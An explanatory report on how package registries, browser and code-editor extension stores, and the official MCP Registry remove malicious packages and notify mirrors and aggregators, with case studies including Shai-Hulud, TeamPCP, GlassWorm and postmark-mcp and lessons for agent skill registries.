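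Researchers rely on mirrors for samples of removed malware. *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* (2024) searched five npm mirrors, twelve PyPI mirrors and six Ruby mirrors. From these and other sources, it obtained the files of 9,141 of 23,730 malicious packages.

The best recent measurement covers Go, a programming language whose packages (called modules) mostly live in their authors' GitHub repositories. Google runs a proxy that keeps copies of the modules, so projects still build if an author deletes the original. In *Beyond Takedown*, Bae and Yagemann (2026) studied a campaign in which attackers copied legitimate modules and added malware. They identified 2,289 malicious versions by scanning modules listed in the proxy's public index.

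Bae and Yagemann report that at least 99.4% of the versions missing from GitHub were still available from the proxy. But they downloaded the modules in July 2025 and checked GitHub for most of them in August, so some of the repositories may still have been online when the proxy supplied the copy. A smaller test avoids this problem, because 74 of the repositories had already gone from GitHub in June and the proxy still supplied the modules from all 74 in July. After they reported the campaign, the Go team dealt with 1,377 versions, and GitHub removed 684 repositories that were still up.

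npm's placeholders may help with mirrors, although nobody seems to have tested this. A placeholder is a new version, so a mirror that ignores deletions should still copy it and offer it as the latest one. The malicious version would stay on the mirror, but only people who asked for it by number would get it.

### Shai-Hulud

Two attacks show how these procedures work in an emergency. Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that spreads by itself), hit npm in September and November 2025. When a developer installed an infected package, the malware searched the machine for passwords and access tokens. If it found an npm token, it used the token to publish infected versions of that developer's packages.

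The worm compromised more than 1,000 npm packages in its two waves, and the wider campaign exposed an estimated 25,000 GitHub repositories, according to figures from the security company ReversingLabs in Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026). The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued a public alert on 23 September, about a week after researchers noticed the first wave. npm does not appear to have published how long each infected version stayed up, so it's hard to say how well the removals went.

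Removing the packages could not have ended the attack by itself, because the attackers could use any stolen token that still worked to publish another infected version. The tokens also gave access to other services. PyPI was not attacked, but its staff learned that compromised repositories had exposed some PyPI tokens and revoked those tokens. If they had waited for a malicious package to appear on PyPI, they would have acted too late to protect the first people who installed it.

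### TeamPCP

In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP used stolen tokens to move from one service to the next. Akamai (2026) traces the campaign to a token stolen from the developers of Trivy, a popular security scanner. On 19 March, the attackers used it to tamper with the version of Trivy that projects run through GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated builds, and collected more credentials from those projects. According to Datadog Security Labs, the campaign then spread first to npm, then to the internal GitHub of Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, then to the security company Checkmarx, and finally to PyPI. At Checkmarx, the attackers altered a GitHub Action and then code editor extensions on Open VSX, an independent extension store.

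They reached PyPI on 24 March through LiteLLM, a package for calling language models from different companies. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* puts the first malicious upload at 10:39 UTC and the second at 10:52. At 11:48, Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, noticed the second one because a bug made it launch copies of itself until the machine crashed. McMahon used Claude to confirm that the package was malicious, and Claude suggested PyPI's address for security reports, according to Willison (2026).

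FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the company then reported the package to PyPI and emailed LiteLLM's maintainers. Other people turned to a public issue on LiteLLM's GitHub page, but the attackers seem to have controlled the maintainer's account. They closed the issue as "not planned", and hundreds of bots filled it with spam. Anyone relying on the project's own page would have been misled. Skills.sh sends malware reports to a skill's author, and this case is a good reason not to do that.

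PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that the first report of the malicious LiteLLM versions arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI quarantined LiteLLM 1 hour 12 minutes after that report, which would be about 13:11 if PyPI counted from the earlier upload. It received 13 reports in all. By the time of the quarantine, people and automated systems had downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installations a week, or about 1,700 a minute. From these figures, PyPI estimated that 40–50% of installations were set to take the newest version.

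A quarantine on PyPI covers a whole project, so nobody could install even the safe versions of LiteLLM from PyPI until administrators lifted the quarantine some time before 20:15. PyPI's developers had foreseen this problem in 2024 but decided not to build a quarantine for single releases yet, because malware in an established project seemed rare.

No one knows when the last copy disappeared. Python's installers keep downloaded packages in a local cache, and FutureSearch warned that they could reinstall the malicious version from there. It told users to take steps that PyPI can't take for them: empty their caches, delete a backdoor the malware might have left and replace every password on the machine.

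The attackers' next PyPI target was Telnyx, a package for telephone services, on 27 March. This time PyPI quarantined the package automatically, which happens once enough trusted reporters flag a package. The quarantine came 3 hours 42 minutes after upload, which was slower than with LiteLLM. The first report arrived after 1 hour 45 minutes, and the quarantine followed nearly two hours later.

Trend Micro's *Analyzing TeamPCP’s Supply Chain Attacks* follows the campaign into April. These are the attacks for which it or PyPI gives times:

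| Date | Target | Service | How long the malware was available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | LiteLLM | PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| 27 March | Telnyx | PyPI | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| 22 April | KICS, a Checkmarx security scanner | Docker Hub, Open VSX and others | About 83 minutes before Docker noticed |
| 23 April | Bitwarden's command-line password manager | npm | 93 minutes |
| 24 April | elementary-data | PyPI | From 22:20 UTC until some time the next day |

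The time given for KICS is probably too short. Trend Micro advises anyone who downloaded the affected images from Docker Hub, a store of ready-to-run software, between 12:35 and 15:41 to assume a compromise. That window is just over three hours, and Docker may have needed the part beyond the given time to clean up.

Most of these removals were quick, but the campaign continued for five weeks. The attackers published the fake Bitwarden release within about a day of attacking KICS, using npm tokens they had stolen there. Trend Micro thinks they probably got into KICS with GitHub tokens from the March attacks. Each service removed its own malicious files, but the others urgently needed a list of the stolen credentials so they could revoke them. That list is harder to provide than a list of malicious packages, because often only the attackers know exactly what they took.

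PyPI now recommends two precautions. One is a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore any version published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have protected users from the malicious versions of both LiteLLM and Telnyx. But FutureSearch discovered the LiteLLM malware because it installed the new version within an hour. If everyone waited three days, such discoveries would come three days later. PyPI is relying on researchers who scan new packages without waiting for someone to be infected, which seems reasonable for ordinary malware but less so for malware designed to fool scanners.

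The other precaution is a lockfile, a list of the exact versions a project uses, with a content hash for each. A project with a lockfile from before 24 March would have kept installing the safe LiteLLM. A developer who created a lockfile during the attack would have recorded the malicious version, but could check the file afterwards to see whether they had it.

### What carries over to skills

Quarantine is the easiest practice to copy. A registry that stores skills can block downloads of a suspect skill while its staff investigate, and restore it if it turns out to be safe. If the registry only links to the files, as skills.sh does, GitHub would also have to block the repository.

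Status markers should also work for skills. For each skill, a registry could easily publish a one-word status that other registries' software can read. It should keep publishing that status after removing the skill, which PEP 792 doesn't provide for. The marker would be most useful with a reason attached. Bae and Yagemann want a similar machine-readable record for Go, covering every version that the proxy's operators have dealt with.

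Placeholders are more complicated for skills because a skill registry can reserve names only in its own list, and many people install skills by GitHub address, which only GitHub can reserve. GitHub could replace a malicious skill with a harmless one that contains a warning, and users who update the skill would then overwrite the malware. But Seddik found that few copies in other repositories are updated when their source is edited, so most would stay unchanged.

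Scanning before publication works if authors upload their skills to a registry. An aggregator that crawls GitHub can scan what it finds, but the author can change the files the next day. PyPI guards against a similar problem by rejecting new files for any release older than 14 days. Skill registries could guard against it by storing and offering only the version they scanned, but they would then have another copy to remove if that version turned out to be malicious.

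npm's habit of removing only the malicious version depends on having versions. If attackers take over a popular skill with no version numbers, the registry has to find the last safe commit and send people there, or else remove the whole skill. And since skills don't formally list their dependencies, a left-pad among skills would probably come as a surprise.

Cooldowns need a trustworthy publication date. npm and PyPI record when they receive each file, but the date on a git commit comes from the author's computer, and an attacker can backdate it. A skill installer could instead use the date a registry first recorded that exact version. Lockfiles are more practical, and some installers already record where a skill came from. If all installers recorded the commit and a content hash, a company could search its machines for a malicious skill in minutes, without comparing files as it may have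 to do now.

The central file store would be the hardest part for agent registries to reproduce. Nearly everyone who installed LiteLLM got it from PyPI, directly or through a mirror, so one administrator could stop most new infections with a single action. A popular skill, however, may be in hundreds of repositories with different owners. Go is a closer comparison than npm or PyPI, because its modules also start out on GitHub and stay available elsewhere after GitHub removes them. But Google runs the main Go proxy, and Bae and Yagemann could get more than a thousand copies dealt with by writing to one team.

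## How do browser and code editor stores disable extensions already installed?

When PyPI's administrators quarantined LiteLLM, they stopped new installations, but the copies people had already downloaded kept working. Delisting a browser extension also stops only new installations, because the browser runs installed extensions from the user's disk.

Google, Mozilla and Microsoft can go further than PyPI because each makes both a store and the program that runs its extensions. Chrome, Firefox and the code editor VS Code download information about removed extensions and disable or uninstall users' copies.

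| | Chrome | Firefox | VS Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What identifies an extension | A 32-letter ID | An ID and a version number | The publisher's name and the extension's name |
| What happens to installed malware | Chrome disables it | Firefox disables it | VS Code uninstalls it |
| Can the user override this? | No | No | No, and VS Code also blocks reinstallation |
| What happens in milder cases | Chrome disables the extension after several weeks, and the user can re-enable it | Firefox disables the extension, and the user can re-enable it | VS Code also uninstalls extensions with a vulnerable dependency |

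### Chrome

Chrome's response depends on how seriously Google views a violation of the store's rules. According to Google's *Chrome Web Store review process*, a developer typically gets 7 to 30 days to fix a minor violation, and users notice nothing. For a more serious violation, Google takes the extension down at once, but installed copies keep working for several weeks. If the developer hasn't fixed the problem by then, Chrome disables those copies and tells users that the extension broke the store's rules.

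Chrome disables malware on every device without that delay and tells the user why. Google doesn't email the developer about the removal and withholds the details to make it harder for attackers to do more harm.

Chrome receives these verdicts when it checks for extension updates, at startup and every few hours, according to Google's *The Chrome Extension update lifecycle*. WonderProxy's *Browser extensions update whenever they feel like it* found a five-hour interval in Chrome 139's source code. A file in Chromium (2021), the open-source project behind Chrome, shows that the reply to an update check can flag an extension as malware, potentially unwanted software or a policy violation. The code matches the flag to the extension's ID and doesn't appear to consider the version, so a flag seems to cover every version. If a later reply omits the malware flag, Chrome automatically lifts that block.

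A second blocklist comes from Safe Browsing, Google's service for detecting dangerous sites and downloads. Chromium includes tests for an extension that is on both lists and is removed from them one at a time, so Google presumably has to clear an extension from both before it works again.

Companies can exempt their own machines by hosting a copy of an extension and setting Chrome to fetch updates from there. Chrome then presumably doesn't receive the store's flags, although it might still receive the Safe Browsing list.

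Since version 117, Chrome has also warned users about installed extensions that are no longer in the store, including ones their developers withdrew. According to Google, users can then remove the extension or hide the warning. A similar warning would suit cases like TrojanPony, where the original account behind the fake skills disappeared.

### Firefox

Mozilla's blocklist can disable an add-on (Firefox's term for extensions and themes) with a hard block, which the user cannot override, or a soft block, which the user can. Mozilla built soft blocks for Firefox 133 and designed them to prevent new installations too. Each blocklist entry names a specific version, according to Mozilla's *AMO Blocklist*, so staff can block a hijacked release without blocking earlier ones. A blocked add-on appears among the user's disabled ones with a label mentioning security or stability, according to Mozilla's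 help pages.

A program on Mozilla's servers checks the blocklist for changes every six hours, so a new block can wait up to six hours before Firefox can download it, and longer if the browser is closed.

Firefox's old blocklist contained text patterns, and the browser had to check every installed add-on against all of them, which became slow as the list grew. Mozilla's *Introducing a scalable add-ons blocklist* (2020) describes the replacement, a stack of Bloom filters that can hold millions of entries in a small file.

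A Bloom filter is a row of $m$ bits that all start at 0. To add an entry, such as an add-on's ID and version, a program runs it through $k$ hash functions. Each function gives a position in the row, and the program sets the bit there to 1. To look up an entry, Firefox computes the same positions. If any of those bits is 0, nobody added the entry. If all of them are 1, somebody probably did, but other entries may have set the same bits by coincidence. After $n$ entries, the chance of such a false match is about

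$$p \approx \left(1 - e^{-kn/m}\right)^k.$$

A single Bloom filter with ten bits per entry and seven hash functions has a false positive rate of about 0.8%, so it would wrongly block roughly one harmless add-on in 120.

Mozilla can eliminate these mistakes because it knows every add-on version it has signed, so it can test them all in advance. Suppose there are 10,000 blocked versions and a million allowed ones, and each filter has a false-match rate of 1%. (These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.)

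1. The first filter contains the 10,000 blocked versions. Mozilla tests the million allowed versions against it, and about 10,000 match by mistake.
2. The second filter contains those 10,000 mistakes. Mozilla tests the blocked versions against it, and about 100 match by mistake.
3. The third filter contains those 100 blocked versions, and Mozilla tests the 10,000 allowed versions from the second filter against it. The process continues until a filter produces no mistakes.

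Firefox checks an add-on against each filter in turn until one doesn't match. The add-on is allowed if that is the first or third filter, and blocked if it is the second or fourth. If every filter matches, the result depends on whether the last one contains blocked or allowed versions. This method gives the right answer for every version that Mozilla tested.

Firefox's bloom filter can give the wrong result for any add-on that was not in the data used to build it. Mozilla's *Ignore bloom filter block result for add-ons unknown to AMO* records that Firefox sometimes blocked privileged add-ons for this reason. The developers fixed this by making Firefox ignore the filter's result for add-ons that AMO (addons.mozilla.org, Mozilla's store) has no record of.

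New versions have the same problem until Mozilla builds a new filter, which by default it does only when more than 5,000 entries have changed. In the meantime, Mozilla publishes short lists of changes, called stashes, which Firefox checks before the filter. A stash can also unblock an add-on, so Mozilla can correct a mistake without replacing the whole filter.

Agent products couldn't easily use the same method because it needs a complete list of harmless versions, and nobody has one for skills. But there are still few enough known malicious skills to block with an ordinary list of hashes.

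### VS Code

VS Code extensions can do anything the editor can, including reading files and running other programs, according to Microsoft's *Extension runtime security*. When Microsoft confirms that an extension is malicious, it removes the extension from its store, the Visual Studio Marketplace, and adds it to a block list. VS Code then uninstalls it. As with skills, uninstalling doesn't undo harm already done.

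Microsoft's *Security and Trust in Visual Studio Marketplace* (2025) reports that Microsoft had reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code and removed 110 by June 2025. If a rescan or sandbox test flags an extension, security engineers examine it before removing it. Microsoft also publishes a list of removed packages. Neither document says how often VS Code downloads the block list.

The block list also covers honest developers' extensions that depend on something dangerous. In November 2018, a popular npm package called event-stream was found to have a malicious dependency, and Microsoft blocked the affected extensions. An update to *Event-Stream Package Security Update* (Maetzel, 2018) shows that only four were still blocked by the following June, after Microsoft had worked with their developers on fixes.

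### How long malicious extensions stay in the store

Once Google flags an extension, Chrome can disable it within hours. But Google has often taken months to flag it.

*What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) identified 10,426 extensions that Google had removed as malware between July 2020 and May 2023. Together they had 280 million users, though that total probably counts people with several of the extensions more than once. It also doesn't measure how many copies kept running after Google removed the extensions.

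The malicious extensions had been in the store for an average of 380 days, according to AdGuard's *Google is failing miserably at weeding out bad extensions, new research indicates*, which summarises the study. Some may have been harmless for part of that time, because an attacker can buy or hijack a legitimate extension and add malware in an update.

In *Did I Vet You Before?*, Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024) collected 366,617 extensions over four years, along with the labels Google gave to those it removed. They estimated that the median time before removal was 282 days for malware and 743 days for policy violations. The estimates account for extensions still in the store, which a simple average of removed ones would leave out. The five hours between Chrome's checks add very little to the 282-day delay.

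Google also kept missing copies of extensions it had already removed. Moreno and colleagues found 17,021 published extensions that probably broke the store's rules, and 86% of them were identical or extremely similar to one Google had removed. Most were probably not dangerous. In the largest groups of rule-breaking extensions, 83% were "new tab" extensions, which typically show a wallpaper when the user opens a tab. But a malicious extension can also return as a copy, and because Chrome flags extensions by ID, a copy published under a new ID needs a new flag.

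### When only one browser's store removes an extension

Chrome and Microsoft Edge are built on the same code, so developers can publish nearly identical extensions in both stores. But the copies have different IDs, and Google's flag for the Chrome copy doesn't affect the Edge copy.

*Two Heads are Better Than One* (Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass, 2026) examines what happens to the Edge copy of an extension after Google removes the Chrome version as malware. The study began with about 6,000 pairs of extensions that a tracking service had matched by name, developer and description. In 79 pairs, Google had at some point removed the Chrome extension as malware. Microsoft had removed the Edge copy in 43 of these, but comparing the code revealed 13 malicious extensions that Microsoft had missed.

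Eleven of the 13 were still available in March 2025, with almost 134,000 users in total. They had stayed on Edge for an average of 551 days after Google removed the Chrome versions, and some had received updates in that time. On 16 December 2025, the researchers reported the seven that were still malicious and available. Microsoft confirmed and removed five within a day. The delay therefore seems to have occurred because nobody told Microsoft, or because Microsoft did not check Google's removals, rather than because the extensions were difficult to judge.

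The true number is probably higher because the matching service relies on names and descriptions, and the researchers found that malicious extensions change their names and developer names more often than other extensions do.

Antivirus programs rarely flag malicious extensions. Moreno and colleagues searched VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, for 5,647 extensions that Google had labelled as malware. VirusTotal had no record of 95% of them, and another 3% had no detections.

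Google publishes reasons for some removals, while Edge and Firefox publish none. It's unclear how complete Google's reasons are. Chaudhry and colleagues found no reason for 72% of removed Chrome extensions, whereas Moreno and colleagues found that Google had labelled 79% as violations. They studied different periods and obtained the labels in different ways, which may explain some of the difference.

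The labels can also change. Chaudhry and colleagues found 104 extensions that had returned to the Chrome store and that Google had at some point removed as malware. Google removed and reinstated one extension several times between November 2022 and July 2024, but labeled it malware only in March 2025. If Microsoft had copied Google's decisions before then and never checked again, it would have missed the malware label.

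### GlassWorm

GlassWorm, a malware campaign that became public in October 2025, spread through several services at once, including two stores for code editor extensions. That month, the security company Wiz reported that developers had accidentally left publishing tokens in public repositories, including some for Open VSX, the Eclipse Foundation's extension store. Another company, Koi Security, then described malicious extensions that attackers had published with some of the leaked tokens. ThaiCERT's *Warning to VSCode Users* (2025) puts the first discovery at 12 extensions across Open VSX and the Visual Studio Marketplace.

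The Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) disputes the claim in Koi's report that the malware was a self-propagating worm. The foundation says the malware stole developers' credentials but didn't spread by itself. It also believes Koi's figure of 35,800 downloads is too high, because the figure includes downloads by bots and downloads the attackers generated to make the extensions look popular.

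The Open VSX team removed the extensions, revoked the tokens and declared the incident closed on 21 October. ThaiCERT reported that the malware was back on Open VSX by 10 November, in three extensions with more than 10,000 downloads.

A much larger wave followed in March 2026. On 13 and 14 March, three security companies published separate reports. Aikido Security covered GitHub repositories and npm packages, Socket covered Open VSX extensions, and Step Security covered Python projects on GitHub. Aikido and Socket called what they found GlassWorm, while Step Security called its findings ForceMemo. OpenSourceMalware's *GlassWorm Invades GitHub, NPM, VS Code, and Python* then argued that all three had found the same campaign.

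| What the attackers compromised | Who reported it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Python repositories on GitHub | Step Security | At least 200 |
| JavaScript and TypeScript repositories on GitHub | Aikido Security | At least 151 |
| Extensions on Open VSX | Socket | 72 |
| npm packages | Aikido Security and OpenSourceMalware | At least 10 |

These add up to the widely quoted total of 433, which is a minimum. Nobody knows how many people installed the malware. The best-known repository OpenSourceMalware lists had 1,460 stars, but the others it names had between 34 and 70. Judging by its name, one of the npm packages was an MCP server.

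The malware looked different on each service. In the npm packages and VS Code extensions, the attackers hid it in invisible Unicode characters, so a reviewer saw what looked like empty text. For the Python projects, they took over developers' GitHub accounts, added malware to the latest commit and overwrote the project's history. The commit kept its original message and author, so it looked legitimate.

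OpenSourceMalware connected the reports by decoding the npm malware, which contained the same Solana blockchain address that Socket and Step Security had found and used some of the same servers. OpenSourceMalware states that the address appears in all three reports, but the passage it quotes from Aikido mentions only the use of Solana. The link to what Aikido reported therefore seems to depend on OpenSourceMalware's own decoding, though the shared address and servers are still strong evidence of a connection.

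The blockchain also made the campaign hard to shut down. Infected machines checked the Solana address every five seconds for a message with the location of the attackers' current server. If someone took that server offline, the attackers could post a new location, and nobody could delete the message. Step Security counted 49 such updates between 27 November 2025 and 13 March 2026. By contrast, taking one website offline had been enough to make every copy of the 40 malicious ClawHub skills harmless.

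Remote disabling could have reached only a small part of this campaign. Editors might have been able to uninstall the 72 extensions, which make up about 17% of the 433 components. npm can't uninstall a package from a user's machine, and the owners of the GitHub projects had to repair their own repositories. The attackers also stole credentials, which could give them access to more accounts, as in the TeamPCP attacks.

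OpenSourceMalware concludes that stores and security companies should share findings as they make them. The March reports support this, because each company had investigated one part of the campaign. If they had shared their findings earlier, npm and GitHub could have searched for the Solana address too.

### Editors that use Open VSX

Cursor and several other editors are based on VS Code's open-source code but get extensions from Open VSX. When the Open VSX team removes an extension, users can no longer install it from there, but the removal alone doesn't uninstall copies they already have.

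Microsoft promises automatic uninstallation only in VS Code. The Eclipse Foundation's update describes removing extensions from Open VSX and sharing information with Microsoft and the makers of other editors, but doesn't mention uninstalling anything. Each editor's maker decides whether to download a block list and what to do with it.

Code editors could probably get much of their information about malicious and removed extensions from Microsoft's lists. Zhauniarovich and Alachkar, in *VSMEx*, already follow these lists to collect samples for research.

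But copying a block list by name could disable harmless extensions too. *Flawed extension scanning*, a post on Cursor's forum, describes a user who had a harmless extension called vscode-checkpoints in VS Code. Somebody else had claimed the same publisher and extension name on Open VSX and uploaded an extension that appeared to steal data. When the user moved to Cursor, it installed the Open VSX version. This is one user's account, but it shows why a removal notice should name the store as well as the extension, so that a block meant for the Open VSX version doesn't also disable the harmless one.

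Removal times also differ between the two stores. *Defending Your IDE*, citing the developers' review of the incident, reports that a malicious version of the Nx Console extension was available for 11 minutes on Microsoft's store and 33 minutes on Open VSX. If editors install updates automatically, a popular extension can reach many machines even in 33 minutes.

### Should a vendor have this power?

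Remote disabling lets a company switch off software that people chose to install. The company may be wrong about the software, or may act for reasons unrelated to security.

In August 2026, Google removed GoFullPage, a screenshot extension with more than 11 million users, and Chrome disabled it for some of them. Brave, a browser that also uses the Chrome Web Store, warned that the extension might be unsafe. But the developer said the cause was a copyright dispute and that Google was working to restore it, according to Android Authority's *Chrome just flagged a hugely popular extension as unsafe* (2026).

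If the developer is right, users lost a working tool and received a misleading warning. Some might have looked for an unofficial copy and risked installing malware. The speed is also odd, because Google's published process allows several weeks before Chrome disables an extension over a policy violation. Google may have started the process before users noticed, or it may not have followed its own rule.

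Microsoft faced a similar complaint in 2025 after it removed Material Theme, which changes the editor's colours and had about 3.9 million installations, and banned its publisher. VS Code uninstalled the theme automatically, according to SC Media's *VS Code theme with nearly 4M installs removed*. The developer, Mattia Astorino, blamed an outdated dependency. He said that removing the dependency would have taken 30 seconds and that nobody at Microsoft had contacted him, according to TechRadar's *VSCode extensions pulled over security risks*. He also acknowledged that the extension included deliberately unreadable code, which would have made it harder for Microsoft to check.

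Mozilla's *Add-ons Blocking Process* requires staff to weigh the risk against the user's choice, the add-on's usefulness and the developer's freedom to distribute it, and to favour security in unclear cases. If they think the developer can fix the problem, they may allow three days for a response before blocking the add-on. A second administrator must approve any block that affects a large number of users, currently more than 100,000 a day. This is a sensible precaution, but one person can still mistakenly block an add-on with 50,000 users.

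Google offers appeals and usually answers within three days, but it may not tell developers accused of malware what they are supposed to have done. Withholding the details makes sense when the developer is an attacker, but it makes a mistaken accusation much harder for an honest developer to challenge.

Letting users override every block would remove most of the vendor's power, but it would also let attackers tell people to switch malware back on. As a better compromise, a vendor can reserve hard blocks for confirmed malware and use soft blocks, which users can override, for the rest. There is little reason to disable installed copies over a copyright dispute, since stopping new installations already limits distribution.

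This compromise works only if the vendor classifies extensions consistently. In one group of about 2,500 nearly identical wallpaper extensions, Moreno and colleagues found that Google labelled 822 as malware, 829 as policy violations and 899 as minor violations. They checked a sample from such groups and found no meaningful difference in behaviour. Under Google's current rules, users could switch some of those extensions back on but not others.

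## How does the official MCP Registry tell other directories about a removal?

When the maintainers of the official MCP Registry remove a server, they change its status from "active" to "deleted". The operators of other directories have to notice the change and decide what to do about it. The maintainers therefore have much less control than Google, which can disable a malicious extension in every copy of Chrome.

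### What the registry holds

Model Context Protocol (2025) announced the registry on 8 September 2025, and it is still in preview. Its backers include Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, it holds only metadata: each server's name, description, version and location. The location is usually a package on npm, PyPI or Docker Hub, or the web address of a remote server. SafeDep's *The State of MCP Registries* shows that the entry for SafeDep's own security tool points to a file in GitHub's container registry.

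Most people never use the official registry directly. Its maintainers expect aggregators to copy the entries, add ratings or security scans, and show the result to users. Some aggregators are also *subregistries*, which offer their data through the same programming interface (API) as the official registry. The maintainers want agent products to read from these instead of the official registry. News of a removal therefore has to pass through at least one other organisation before it reaches most users.

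Publishers must prove they control the GitHub account or web domain in a server's name. This makes impersonation harder, but a publisher with a verified account can still upload malware. The maintainers leave code scanning to npm, PyPI and Docker Hub, and to the aggregators.

This division of work is sensible for a small project, but an aggregator's staff might assume that the official registry has already checked its entries. The maintainers warn them to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The arrangement is weakest for remote servers, which have no package for npm or PyPI to scan.

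### What the maintainers remove

Under the Model Context Protocol's moderation policy, the registry's maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work at all. They keep servers that are buggy, duplicate what another server does, contain adult content or have security vulnerabilities. They prefer an open registry and leave stricter moderation to subregistries.

A server that accidentally exposes its users' files can therefore remain "active" indefinitely, and some of these servers will never be fixed. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that coding agents install deprecated servers they remember from their training data, including some with serious vulnerabilities. Marking a server as deleted may not stop these installs, because an agent working from memory may not check any registry.

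The policy also counts "hacking tools" as illegal content, but npm accepts security-testing tools if their publishers declare them. A server could therefore be allowed on npm and still break the MCP Registry's rules. An aggregator that treated every deleted server as malware would mislabel it.

### How news of one removal spreads

Suppose the author of tidy-invoices also publishes an MCP server, with its code on npm and an entry in the official registry. (This server is invented too.) A user notices that the server steals passwords.

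Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells the user to report to npm and to open an issue in the registry's GitHub repository with a title beginning "Abuse report:". Staff at npm can remove only the code, and the registry's maintainers can change only the registry entry.

If the maintainers agree that the server is malicious, they change its status. The relevant part of the entry might look like this before and after the change:

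```json
{
  "status": "active",
  "statusChangedAt": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z"
}
```

```json
{
  "status": "deleted",
  "statusChangedAt": "2026-12-07T14:20:00Z",
  "statusMessage": "Malware: sends cloud passwords to the author"
}
```

The rest of the entry normally stays readable through the API, so anyone can still look up what the maintainers removed. They overwrite or erase an entry only in extreme cases, such as when the description itself is unlawful.

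An aggregator can then request everything that has changed since its last visit:

```text
GET /v0.1/servers?updated_since=2026-12-07T14:00:00Z
```

The registry's reply includes the deleted server. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators*, aggregators "may prefer" to remove deleted servers from their own lists.

| Step | Who takes it | Is it required? |
|---|---|---|
| Report the server to npm and to the MCP Registry | Anyone who finds the malware | No |
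| Remove the package | npm's staff | Only under npm's own rules |
| Set the status to "deleted" | The registry's maintainers | Yes, under their policy, but without a deadline or guarantee |
| Keep the entry readable | The registry's maintainers | Yes, except in extreme cases |
| Check for changes about once an hour | Aggregators | No, but the maintainers expect it |
| Update the copied status | Aggregators | No, but the maintainers recommend it |
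| Delist the server | Aggregators | No |
| Disable installed copies | Nobody | The process has no such step |

Aggregators have no obligation to act on a removal. Anyone can copy the registry without logging in, so the maintainers may not know who all the aggregators are.

Aggregators also differ in how often they check. Toolbase-AI's *MCP Subregistry*, free software for running a subregistry, synchronises daily. It can also copy from other registries besides the official one, so news of a removal may have to pass through two or more registries.

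Some aggregators could miss a removal even if they check every hour. Since February 2026, the registry's ordinary list has left out deleted servers, but a request with `updated_since` includes them. An aggregator that downloads the ordinary list and only adds new entries will keep a deleted server forever. Some PyPI mirrors keep deleted packages for the same reason. The maintainers' guide for aggregators doesn't mention this difference, but one extra sentence could fix that.

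The February update also lets publishers change the status of their own servers, which helps honest developers who rename or retire one. But it makes "deleted" harder to interpret. According to the guide, it typically means that a server broke the rules, whereas now the publisher may have withdrawn it. The status message can include the reason, but it is optional and free-form, so an aggregator's software can't rely on it to identify malware.

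It is unclear whether a publisher can reverse a removal by the maintainers. The registry allows a server to go from "deleted" back to "active", and anyone with permission to publish a server can change its status. Unless a separate check prevents this, an attacker could keep restoring a malicious server until the maintainers blocked the account.

Attackers may also be able to list a removed remote server under another name. The registry normally prevents two servers from claiming the same web address. But in a discussion of a proposed code change, pree-dew (2026) explained that marking a server as deleted frees its address for a new entry. This makes sense when an honest developer renames a server, but to keep malware out, the maintainers would need a separate list of banned addresses.

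### The warning about slow directories

An engineer who worked on Microsoft's extension store and its .NET package collection, NuGet, anticipated much of this in 2025. In *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*, discussion 50 in the registry's GitHub repository, the engineer asked how aggregators would learn about a deletion. At the time, it seemed that a deleted server would just disappear from the registry's list.

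The engineer mainly worried that a slow aggregator could keep offering a malicious server after the maintainers removed it. The registry and its aggregators would be "collectively responsible for keeping the ecosystem clean", whereas most public registries can remove a package themselves. The engineer also asked whether the maintainers would publish a log of deletions, so aggregators wouldn't have to download the whole list each time.

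A maintainer replied that npm, PyPI and other services that host the code would be responsible for deleting it, but called this view "perhaps naive / insufficient". The maintainer agreed that the registry probably needed a central way to handle removals. The project had no long-term staff for this, so the process would have to be automated or rely on the community. A log of deletions seemed reasonable, but nobody had designed one. In another reply, someone suggested keeping malicious entries in the registry with a label, which is close to what the maintainers do now.

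The maintainers returned to the problem on 2 October 2025. Model Context Protocol's meeting minutes (2025) list several ways to notify subregistries, including an RSS feed and webhooks, which are automatic messages to another service. They favoured `updated_since` as a simpler short-term solution. They also discussed what to do if a server's name was itself illegal, because an entry announcing the deletion would repeat the name. One suggestion, which they called "hacky", was to email everyone on their list of people interested in API updates if this happened.

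The maintainers then documented `updated_since` in Model Context Protocol's *modelcontextprotocol/registry v1.3.0*, a release of the registry's software. Together with the February changes, it gives aggregators most of what the engineer wanted from a log. They can fetch recent deletions, with the time of each and sometimes a reason. But the engineer's concern about slow aggregators still applies, because each aggregator has to request the deletions and the maintainers can't make it act on them.

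### postmark-mcp

The first known malicious MCP server, postmark-mcp, appeared on npm a week after the registry opened. It let an agent send email through the Postmark service. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the package's first upload to 15 September 2025 and its first malicious version, 1.0.16, to 17 September. From that version on, the package secretly sent a copy of every email to an address its developer controlled.

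Koi, the security company that discovered the malware, contacted the developer, who didn't reply but deleted the package from npm. Koi doesn't say when the developer deleted it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September, so the malicious version was probably available for no more than eight days.

It's a little strange that the developer could delete the package without npm's help, because Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week, far above npm's usual download limit for withdrawing a package. The developer may have acted within the first 72 hours, when that limit doesn't apply, or npm's staff may have been involved, since Koi had also reported the package to them.

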